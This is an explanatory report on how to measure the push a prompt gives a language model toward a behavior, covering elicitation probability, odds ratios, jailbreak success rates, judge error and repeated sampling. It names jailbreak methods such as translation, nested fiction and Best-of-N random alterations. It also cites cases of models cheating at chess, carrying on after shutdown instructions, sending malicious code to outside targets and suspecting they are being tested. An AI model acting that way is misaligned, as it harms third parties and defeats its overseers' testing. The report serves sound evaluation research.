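# Measuring how strongly an input pushes a language model toward a behavior

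## What it means for a prompt to push a model

Measuring how strongly an input, or prompt, pushes a large language model toward a behavior means measuring how far it moves the probability of that behavior. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. A prompt therefore determines a probability distribution over whole answers, and the user sees one draw from it. Developers train their models to refuse some requests and avoid some conduct, such as deceiving the user, but this training makes the unwanted answers less probable, not impossible. Some inputs make them more probable again. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, an input intended to make the model comply with a request that its developer trained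 it to refuse.

Because a model samples its answers, the same prompt can produce a behavior on one run and not on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested 876 harmful requests on four small models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each request ran 20 times, with five random seeds (the numbers that start a random draw) at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, different seeds led to different verdicts for 12.6% to 23.6% of the requests, depending on the model. One request for harmful instructions brought 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers over its 20 runs across all four temperatures, so a tester who tried it once could have seen any of these outcomes.

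### The behavior and its probability

A measurement starts with a precise definition of the target behavior, which is what the model may or may not do. A loose definition can make the measurement misleading. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique of research on whether AI systems covertly pursue their own goals, discusses a study of models that cheat at chess against a strong engine. The study's definition of a hack included unexpected moves, because they might be attempts to confuse the engine, but that definition fits ordinary blunders equally well.

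A judge then decides whether each output shows the behavior. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule (such as a search for certain words) or another model. The choice of judge affects the results. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Larsen tested, 32% of requests had unstable verdicts across the 20 runs under one judge and 27.3% under another. The definition of the behavior can matter more than the judge. For the request with 3 refusals, 8 of 20 runs (40%) show the behavior if only full answers count, and 17 of 20 (85%) do if partial answers count as well.

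Once the behavior and the judge are fixed, the quantity to measure is the elicitation probability: the probability that one sampled output to a fixed input shows the target behavior. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define it as an expected value, which comes to the same thing as

p(x) = Pr[ B(o) = 1 ], with o ~ D(x).

Here x is the input, D(x) is the model's distribution over outputs to x, and o is one output from that distribution. B(o) equals 1 if the output shows the behavior and 0 if it does not, and the elicitation probability p(x) is the probability that B(o) equals 1. A single run is not enough to determine p(x), since one refusal is compatible with both p(x) = 0.01 and p(x) = 0.5. If the behavior appears in k of n independent runs, k/n is the natural estimate. Jones and colleagues found many queries whose elicitation probability is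 below 0.01 but above zero, including some that a model refuses on most runs. They use the largest elicitation probabilities in a test set to forecast failures at the scale of a public release.

D(x) also depends on the temperature, the limit on answer length and the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's words), all of which the operator sets. An elicitation probability is therefore incomplete without these settings. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a critique of how testers compare attack results, includes them in its definition of the system under test.

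### Why a high rate need not mean a strong push

An input can have an elicitation probability of 90% without pushing the model much, because the model may behave the same way without it. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues, who had written 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI providers. With no jailbreak and a single attempt, these requests succeeded 31% of the time on one model and 52% on another, and in some categories 80% to 94% of the time. The rates were high partly because some requests did not violate the policies under any reasonable reading, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

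Measuring influence requires a baseline, which is a matched input without the feature under study. Pressure is the change in the odds of the target behavior when the input under study replaces the baseline. A jailbreak that raises the compliance rate on a request from 88% to 90% barely changes the odds, while one that raises it from 0.1% to 2% multiplies them by about 20. A ranking by success rate would still put the second jailbreak far below the first.

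The word "matched" is important in that definition. Summerfield and colleagues complain that much research on misbehaving models has no control condition, so it implicitly compares them with perfect behavior, which no system with random outputs will show. They also question the controls that do exist. Suppose a model is instructed to finish a set of problems, then midway is instructed to shut itself down, and it sometimes carries on. An input with no shutdown instruction is a poor baseline, because any contradictory instructions might produce the same wavering. Summerfield and colleagues suggest an innocuous parallel, in which a model is instructed to recommend one dessert and told that another is better. If the model wavers just as often there, the theme of shutdown has exerted no pressure, whatever the raw rate was. The choice of baseline determines which feature of the prompt the pressure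 is attributed to, so two researchers with different baselines can report different pressures for the same prompt without either miscalculating.

### Points, odds and log-odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p), and an odds ratio is the odds under one condition divided by the odds under another, as the tutorial *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* defines them. For an input x and a baseline input x₀,

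odds ratio = [ p(x) / (1 − p(x)) ] ÷ [ p(x₀) / (1 − p(x₀)) ].

An odds ratio of 1 means no push, a ratio above 1 means a push toward the behavior, and a ratio below 1 means a push away from it. The natural logarithm of the odds ratio is the change in log-odds, which is zero, positive or negative in these three cases, respectively.

| Baseline → input under study | Change in points | Ratio of rates | Odds ratio | Change in log-odds | Extra cases per 10,000 runs |
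|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% → 10% | 8 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 1.69 | 800 |
| 50% → 58% | 8 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 0.32 | 800 |
| 0.01% → 0.02% | 0.01 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.69 | 1 |

A rise from 2% to 10% and a rise from 50% to 58% are both 8 percentage points, but the first takes a much stronger push. It multiplies the odds by 5.4, from 0.0204 to 0.111, while the second multiplies them by only 1.38, from 1 to 1.38. A push with an odds ratio of 5.4 would take a model from 50% to about 84%, whereas one with an odds ratio of 1.38 would take a model from 2% to only 2.7%. This is roughly why Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, prefer odds ratios to differences in rates.

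Unlike the plain ratio of rates, the odds ratio gives the same size of push whichever outcome the tester counts. When compliance rises from 2% to 10%, its rate is multiplied by 5, but the refusal rate falls from 98% to 90%, a factor of only 0.92. The odds ratio is 5.4 for compliance and 1/5.4 for refusal. Pushes also combine simply on the odds scale if they act independently. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), a study of which items models pick in comparisons, treats an item's odds of winning as a product of one multiplier for each feature the item has. Taking logs turns this product into a sum of log-odds, which makes it possible to estimate the effects of several features from one data set. This assumes that the features act independently, which may not be true.

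The odds ratio is close to the ratio of rates only when the behavior is rare. Averaging rates across requests before calculating it can also understate the push on each request. For example, if an input multiplies the odds of the behavior by 5.4 on two requests with baselines of 2% and 50%, the average rate rises from 26% to about 47%. The odds ratio between those averages is only 2.5, less than half the odds ratio for either request. It is better to calculate pressure separately for each request, or to use a statistical model that gives each request its own baseline.

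Percentage points are the right scale for counting incidents. If users send an input 10,000 times, a rise of 8 points means 800 more outputs with the behavior, whether the baseline was 2% or 50%. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*, an article for researchers in global health, gives the example of a subsidy that raises the uptake of malaria testing from 0.01% to 0.02%. The rate has doubled, but the gain of 0.01 points may not justify the cost. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the main reporting standard for clinical trials, recommends reporting both absolute and relative measures for yes-or-no outcomes, because relative measures are generally steadier across populations with different baselines but can exaggerate effects on rare outcomes when reported alone. This advice also applies to language models, since most of the behaviors that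 worry AI developers are rare. A reader can compute every column of the table from the baseline rate and the new rate.

### The input, the model and the harm

Testers often use one success rate to answer several questions. Chouldechova and colleagues note that testers cite the same kind of figure to claim that one attack is better than another and that one system is safer than another. But an input's strength, a model's susceptibility, and the resulting harm are separate things.

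We measure an input's strength by comparing it with other inputs on the same model, and a model's susceptibility by comparing it with other models on the same inputs. Models can differ greatly in susceptibility. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight recent models through the same 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. The share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party ranged from 0% for two of the models to 60% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Some of that spread may not reflect a difference in underlying disposition, because some of the models with low rates often reasoned that they might be in an alignment test.

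In the same investigation, the investigators held the model fixed and varied the input by replaying a real incident with edits to the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 received. As many as 16 edits suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the exercise made no visible difference, and the model attacked in every observed run. When the investigators added a section explicitly instructing it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs, so the instruction was clearly a strong push away from the behavior. The effect of the 16 edits is less certain. If they reduced the attack rate from 99.9% to 99%, that would be a substantial push, with an odds ratio of about 0.1, but a few dozen runs would probably miss it.

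Susceptibility can mean more than one thing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, distinguishes how often an attack succeeds from whether any attempt on a scenario succeeds. In areas such as cyberattacks and influence operations, attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated search could still find an attack that worked in most scenarios.

It would be convenient if strength and susceptibility were two numbers that one could measure separately and add. Test theory, the statistics behind school examinations, has a model of just this kind, the Rasch model. Applied to prompts, it reads

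log-odds of the behavior = s(model) + d(input).

Subtracting the baseline input's log-odds from those of the input under study cancels s(model), so an input would exert the same pressure on every model. This is somewhat useful as an approximation. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to the responses of other models and used it to predict a new model's attack success rate from its responses to five requests. The predictions were off by 12.5 points on average under one of the two judges.

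Researchers have found that the same input can push different models in different directions. In the *Propensity Inference* experiments, Järviniemi and colleagues added content unrelated to the task. Unsanctioned behavior became more common in Anthropic's models and less common in Meta's, and hardly changed in Google's. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which tests models in Indian languages, reports the effect of language separately for each model because the pooled odds ratios average effects that run in opposite directions, so a pooled ratio near 1 can result from two strong effects. The effect of an input can also vary by subject within one model. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) found that added text changed the answers of a model they studied closely less when the question concerned a familiar person or place.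 Pressure is therefore a property of an input and a model together, under stated sampling settings, and "a strong jailbreak" means one that has been strong on the models tested.

How much harm a push does depends on facts outside the pair. All the malicious code in the 100 scenarios went to simulated targets, so it did no damage even at a rate of 60%. A model that gives out dating tips 94% of the time does no damage either. A small push could matter far more if many people send the request and the answer gives real help with something dangerous. Expected harm depends on how many percentage points the input adds to the behavior's rate, how often the input occurs, and how much damage the behavior does each time. A laboratory measurement of pressure provides only the first of these.

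The evidence on pressure starts with counts of successful attacks, which are common but hard to compare. Sampling a model's responses to one prompt repeatedly gives an estimate of that prompt's elicitation probability, and testers who can read the model's probabilities need less sampling. Experiments that change one part of the input, or of the model's reasoning, show which part pushes the model toward the behavior. Tests on other models show whether the push transfers, and records after release show whether test results predict what deployed models do. Evidence on real misuse comes last because misuse also depends on what people do with the answers.

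## Attack success rates and when they can be compared

The most common evidence that an input pushes a model toward a behavior is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that a judge counts as having produced the target behavior. A tester makes five choices to measure it. The first three are a set of harmful requests, a transformation to apply to each one (such as wrapping it in a story or adding a suffix), and a target system with particular settings. The other two are a judge to mark each answer as a success or a failure, and a rule for aggregating the marks when a request has more than one attempt.

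An attack success rate (ASR) is usually a share of requests rather than of attacks, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out. When each request gets one attempt, it counts as a success if the model's answer does. Under ASR@N, a request counts if at least one of N attempts succeeds, so a tester can raise the rate by making more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that papers often define their ASR ambiguously and that the code released with them often omits the calculation.

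### The quantity behind the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues ask what quantity an ASR estimates. They compare ASRs to survival rates in a clinical trial where 65% of patients survive three years on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. These figures are useful to doctors as estimates of survival among patients in general. Comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other would be invalid, however many patients took part.

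An estimand is the true quantity that an estimate is meant to approximate. For an ASR, the threat model defines the estimand. It specifies a criterion for undesirable behavior, a distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access and resources. The tester never observes the criterion or the distribution directly, so they use a judge in place of the first and a list of requests in place of the second.

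Two ASRs are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which requires that comparing the two estimands bear on the claim the tester wants to make. The second is measurement validity, which requires each ASR to measure its own estimand accurately. Larger samples and confidence intervals do not guarantee either condition, and neither does a precise definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a tester who defines undesirable behavior as any answer containing the word "hibiscus", which is easy to measure but has nothing to do with safety.

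The choice of requests often makes ASRs hard to compare. Chu and colleagues, who compared the 17 jailbreak methods discussed earlier, reported that requests about political activities had the highest ASR of any category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's policy and found that complying with one would clearly violate it, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Even with better requests, a comparison between categories would be doubtful, because one category may contain easier requests than another. The comparison would make more sense if the requests in each category came from real conversations with a deployed system, because the rates would then measure how often the system complies with each kind of request in actual use.

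### One attempt against many

Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Their own attack, which varies the sampling settings, had an ASR of 89%. The other, an automated search for a suffix that weakens refusals, had an ASR of 31%. But their attack drew 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the suffix attack drew only one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. The two rates estimate different quantities, so they cannot be used to determine which attack is more effective.

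Chouldechova and colleagues then ran an experiment to separate the effect of the settings from that of repetition. They used the same 100 requests and the same 49 combinations of sampling settings, added two higher temperatures, and drew 49 answers to each request under each combination. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-attempt ASR stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings and rose only at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 ASR rose as the settings allowed more randomness.

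The two rates diverged because a higher temperature spreads success over more requests. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. For example, suppose a higher temperature changes the success probabilities of two requests from 40% and 0% to 35% and 5%. The average stays at 20%, but the expected ASR over 49 attempts rises from 50% to about 96%, because a request with a 5% chance will probably succeed at least once. A higher ASR@N alone therefore does not show that the average elicitation probability has risen, although on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat the one-attempt rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

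### What an imperfect judge does to the rate

Even if two estimands match, the judge can distort the comparison. A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it marks as successes. If the true one-attempt success rate is a, then on average

observed rate = TPR·a + FPR·(1 − a).

If a judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, a true attack success rate of 10% appears as 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%, and a true rate of 2% appears as 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 98% = 11.6%. The ratio between the two rates shrinks from 5 to about 1.6, and the odds ratio from 5.4 to about 1.7. At the lower rate, false positives account for 9.8 of the 11.6 percentage points. A judge that makes errors at the same rates on both inputs will make a push look weaker than it is, and the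 distortion is worst for rare behaviors.

If the judge's error rates differ between two systems, their observed success rates can differ when their true rates are equal, even if the judge's overall accuracy is the same on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly. It makes more false positives on one system and misses more successes on the other, so the observed rates are 60% and 46%.

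The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge. The rates were 64% and 36% under a judge based on ChatGPT. At least one of these rankings is wrong, unless the two judges used different definitions of success. The choice of judge can also distort comparisons of attacks. Attacks that add nonsensical text may cause the model to give incoherent answers, which some judges wrongly count as compliance.

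### Correcting the rate

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

a = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges from the equation above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the two error rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers with known correct labels. In the example, the correction turns 18% back into 10% and 11.6% back into 2%.

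This correction works less well when the behavior is rare. Suppose the true FPR is 10%, but the tester estimates it from a sample as 9% or 11%. An observed rate of 11.6% then becomes 3.2% or 0.8% after correction, a fourfold difference. The tester would need about 900 human-labeled failures to bring the standard error of the FPR estimate down to one percentage point. If the observed rate is below the estimated FPR, the corrected rate is negative.

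The correction also becomes unstable when TPR − FPR is small, since this difference is the denominator. If it is 0.1, any error in the observed rate grows tenfold. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies this problem and the practice of measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model. In one test, two judges marked answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually ahead by 4.8 percentage points, but the uncorrected marks put Qwen ahead by about 12. Correcting the marks with shared error rates increased Qwen's apparent lead to 33 points under one judge and 22 under the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero.

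Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval for one judge then ran from a 64-point lead for Qwen to a 53-point lead for Gemma. It was this wide because the judges were poor at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. A method that starts from the human labels and gives a weak judge little weight found the right leader, but its estimated lead of 13 to 15 points was too large. The judges were assessing correctness rather than harm, but the arithmetic is the same. A tester comparing two models or two attacks should have human labels for answers from both, and should be wary of any correction if the judge is weak on either.

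### How accurate the judges are

Recent tests of judges seem to disagree sharply. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges common in jailbreak research on two sets of human-labeled answers. On the larger set of 400 answers, the best judge was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores each part. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and had a false positive rate of 5.8%. The HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognize harmful compliance, agreed 88.3% of the time.

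*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much worse result for the same HarmBench classifier, with accuracy as low as 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to unmodified harmful requests, and 58% on answers from a larger Gemma model. Another judge, JailJudge, had little ability to rate harmful answers above harmless ones. Its results on Llama's answers ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

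The choice of answers probably explains much of the gap. *Coin Flip* collected 6,642 human labels, all for answers that an automated judge had already flagged as harmful. For the accuracy comparison, it also balanced the sample between harmful and harmless answers. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which any judge gets right. The near-chance accuracy therefore describes contested answers rather than everything a model writes. But contested answers strongly affect an ASR, because obvious refusals don't count as successes.

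Refusals cannot be the whole explanation, because Mu's second set also excluded them and JADES still reached 95.2% accuracy on it. JailbreakBench's judge reached 85.5%, but more than a third of the successes it reported were false, because real successes were a minority of this set and even a modest false positive rate produced many false ones. A judge's accuracy evidently depends heavily on which models and attacks produced the answers, so an accuracy figure from one test does not carry over to a new one.

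False positives especially distort comparisons of attacks that make many attempts. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request, stopping when the judge flags an answer as harmful. In one comparison, this attack had the highest ASR, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision (the share of flagged answers that were actually harmful). This adjustment corrects for false successes but not for missed ones. Using a panel of judges did not reliably fix the problem, because on some requests almost all the judges agreed on the wrong verdict.

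Judges can also badly undercount compliance. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight models sort the same 900 answers from Qwen 2.5 7B into refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. Llama 3.1 8B labeled 1.0% of the answers as compliance, while gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, labeled 24.8%, the highest share of the eight. On 900 answers from a Gemma model, Llama labeled none as compliance, while Bin Safi's reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled 14.2%.

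Llama nonetheless agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of the Gemma answers. The reference judge labeled 71.6% of them refusals, so a judge that always answered "refusal" would have done nearly as well. When the small judges erred, they mostly mistook compliance for evasion. Some attacks place the harmful content in fiction or history, and the grading instructions listed fiction and educational overviews as signs of evasion. The small models seem to have labeled these answers by their style rather than their content.

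Bin Safi did not establish correct labels for the whole set, so the 25-fold gap shows disagreement between judges, not measured error. But human readers of a small sample found compliance in roughly 27% of each model's answers, which suggests that the small judges were badly wrong and that even the reference judge was too strict. Among the other judges, the highest compliance rate was about twice the lowest for the Qwen answers and 2.7 times the lowest for the Gemma answers. The problem may be specific to small general-purpose models that must reply with a single word, since Bin Safi did not test classifiers trained for the task. A tester can easily catch this failure by counting how often the judge used each label, since hundreds of evasions and no compliances would be a reason to read the evasions.

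### When the protocol decides the ranking

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows several of these problems in one experiment. It tests eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests and three judges. The first judge looks for refusal phrases and counts any answer without one as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences. The third is a language model that follows a written rubric to score how specific and convincing the answer is. The table gives ASRs for the unchanged requests and four of the attacks, averaged over the three models.

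| Input | Refusal-phrase check | Trained classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less widely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Automated refinement of the prompt | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Nested fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Unchanged request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks under the first two judges and the worst under the rubric. When the researchers read 50 of one model's final answers, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains no refusal phrase but gives no help. The rubric was stricter than the classifier on translation but more lenient on the fictional scenario, which never succeeded under the classifier and succeeded 37.3% of the time under the rubric. No single adjustment could therefore convert one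 judge's rates into another's.

The number of attempts had an equally large effect. On the model Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time under the rubric, against 32% for the fictional scenario. The rewriting attack could generate up to 25 answers per request, while the fictional scenario had one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five answers, the fictional scenario rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The change also reduced rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. The researchers did not repeat the full experiment or validate the rubric judge against human labels, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the reversals are large enough to show that the ranking of attacks depends on how they are tested.

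### The plain request as a control

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the effect of repeating requests without any attack. With one attempt each, none of the 50 unchanged requests succeeded on Llama 2 7B under any of the three judges. The researchers then had the model answer each request 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. The ASR rose to 100% under the refusal-phrase check, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric.

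Some of the added successes may be errors, since the judge can misgrade each new answer. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with an FPR of only 1% would wrongly count about 39.5% of requests as successful after 50 attempts each, if its errors were independent and no attempt really succeeded. Because these errors accumulate, a tester cannot correct an ASR@N by putting the judge's error rates for single answers into the formula above. One of the researchers estimated from an informal reading that the real success rate for the 100 repetitions was about 42%, which suggests that many of the successes were genuine. A refusal on the first attempt therefore did not reliably predict that the model would keep refusing.

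Chouldechova and colleagues had found something similar with the 160 requests from the comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. They sent each request unchanged to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had an ASR of 88% on Llama 2 with about as many attempts, and many of the others were below 60%. The comparison is rough, because the judges differed and such a high temperature favors repeated sampling. Even so, many elaborate jailbreaks may have achieved little more than repetition alone would have.

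To measure how much an attack adds, testers should compare its success rate with that of the plain request, using the same settings, judge and number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a stricter control: making small random changes to the plain request on each attempt. An attack that does no better than these controls may still be useful for finding harmful answers, but the comparison gives no evidence that its wording makes the model more likely to give them.

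A mismatched control can also hide a real push. On Llama 2, the fictional scenario succeeded on 30% of requests in a single attempt, while plain requests, also in a single attempt, succeeded on 0 of 50. The scenario would look like a failure if its 30% were compared with the 50% that plain requests reached with 100 attempts. An average rate as high as about 6% could plausibly produce zero successes in 50 plain requests, and even with that baseline, the odds ratio would be nearly 7. It is best to calculate the odds ratio from one-attempt rates, because the gap between two ASR@N figures changes with N even if neither elicitation probability does.

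### Finding weaknesses and ranking systems

Success counts are still useful because one confirmed harmful answer proves that the system can produce it under the tested settings, so its elicitation probability is above zero. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of testing, as an "existence proof", from most of their criticism. It doesn't require an estimate of how often an attack works, but someone must confirm the answer because automated judges are often wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

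ASR can also rank systems if every system faces the same protocol and the gaps are large compared with the judge's errors. In July 2026, for example, the research organization FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reported tests of seven models from four developers on requests about cyberattacks and weapons. The tests used 1,000 randomly assembled combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 assembled by an expert. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject area. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the expert's were universal. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231. None was universal on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or their predecessors Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

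Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against 600 human-labeled answers and reported its errors by model and subject, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes overall, and no more than 4.6% for any model. False positives at that rate could not bring an ineffective jailbreak above the 75% threshold, so they cannot explain why one model had hundreds of universal jailbreaks and another had none.

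Missed successes are a bigger concern. The judge missed 23.6% of real successes overall and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of the successes of every biology jailbreak, even one that worked on every request would score only 67%, below the threshold. The miss rate evidently varies across jailbreaks, because ten of the expert's combinations did pass in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low. The labeled answers from Claude and GPT models probably included too few successes to show how often the judge misses them on those models.

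The models were not all tested at the same reasoning level, which sets how much a model deliberates before answering. It was medium for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the first round and high for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference worked against the two models that did best. The broad division between the two groups is therefore fairly convincing for these attacks, but it may not hold for attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which the researchers left out. The leaderboard also can't be used to rank the four models with zero universal jailbreaks against one another.

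## Sampling the same prompt many times

A tester who draws one output per request can estimate the average elicitation probability across the requests, but not how much it varies between them. Suppose two sets of requests both have an ASR@1 of 10%. In the first set, every request succeeds with probability 0.1 on each attempt. In the second, a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do. With 20 attempts per request, the expected ASR rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, in the first set but stays at 10% in the second. A persistent user could therefore get an answer to almost any request in the first set, which one output per request wouldn't reveal.

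Real models are often closer to the uniform set than a single test suggests. The plain requests that Nguyen and colleagues repeated 100 times were one example. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. For each request, they took one greedy output (the model always picks its most probable next token) and then sampled 10,000 outputs at a temperature of 1.0.

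| Model | Requests answered harmfully in one greedy output | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The safety ranking also changed. With few samples per request, Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen 2.5 7B, but with 1,000 it answered more. The figures in the last column are probably too high, because the judge's false positives accumulate with repeated attempts. But the same judge flagged only 18% of requests for Olmo, so its errors probably don't explain most of the rise for the Llama models.

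### How many samples a probability needs

If a behavior with true probability p appears in k of n runs, the standard error of the estimate k/n is about √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is 10%, 100 runs give a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is good enough for most purposes. When p is 0.1%, 100 runs will usually not produce the behavior even once. If the behavior never appears in n runs, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n, so 100 runs without it are compatible with any probability up to about 3%. Reducing the standard error to about a third of p takes around ten occurrences, which means about 100,000 runs if p is 1 in 10,000.

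This is a problem for measuring pressure because the behavior is usually rare at baseline, and if it never appears in the baseline samples, they give only a lower limit on the odds ratio.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They make a less safe version of the model by shifting its internal activations, sample from that version, and then correct for the change. Each harmful output counts not as one success but as

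weight = (its probability under the original model) ÷ (its probability under the altered model).

If the alteration makes a harmful answer 1,000 times as probable, each appearance of that answer is given a weight of one thousandth. The average weight across all samples is an unbiased estimate of the original elicitation probability, as long as the altered model can produce every harmful output that the original can. In the reported tests, the method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's internals, so an outside tester can't use it on most commercial systems.

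A precise estimate for one wording may not hold for other wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to attack the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A tester interested in the request rather than the exact prompt should therefore use some of the samples to test different wordings.

### Why success rates follow a power law

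For a single request with success probability p, the chance that N independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. The average over many requests falls more slowly. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, were the first to report the pattern for jailbreaks. Their attack sends randomly altered copies of a request until one gets a harmful answer. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain requests succeeded 0.6% of the time on a single attempt. The attack reached 41% with 100 copies and 78% with 10,000, after the researchers had checked every flagged answer by hand. Over most of this range, on this model and others, the results fitted

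−log(ASR@N) ≈ a·N^(−b),

where a and b are constants for each model. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the ASR after 10,000 text attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how exponential curves for single requests can average to a power law. The easy requests succeed early, so the remaining failures come increasingly from requests with tiny success probabilities. How fast the average failure rate falls depends on how many such requests there are. If the density of success probabilities p near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1), the average failure rate after N attempts falls as N^(−b). Under mild conditions, a power law in N also implies a tail of this shape. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed on the Best-of-N data that individual requests followed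 the exponential curve. Llama 3 8B did not follow the power law. Its ASR rose faster because the attack broke every request within the budget and there was no tail of very hard ones.

Randomly changing the text also affects the chance of at least one success. Suppose half of the altered copies of a request always succeed and half never do. Sending one randomly chosen copy 20 times has a 50% chance of producing a success, while sending 20 different copies once each will almost certainly produce one, even though the average success probability per attempt is the same. In the experiments by Hughes and colleagues, 500 altered copies succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as 500 repetitions of the plain text, depending on the model. When they resent successful text prompts, only about 30% of the new answers were harmful. An ASR@N for altered copies therefore measures how well a search over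 many inputs works, and an input found this way is often not a reliable jailbreak.

### Predicting ASR@N from a small sample

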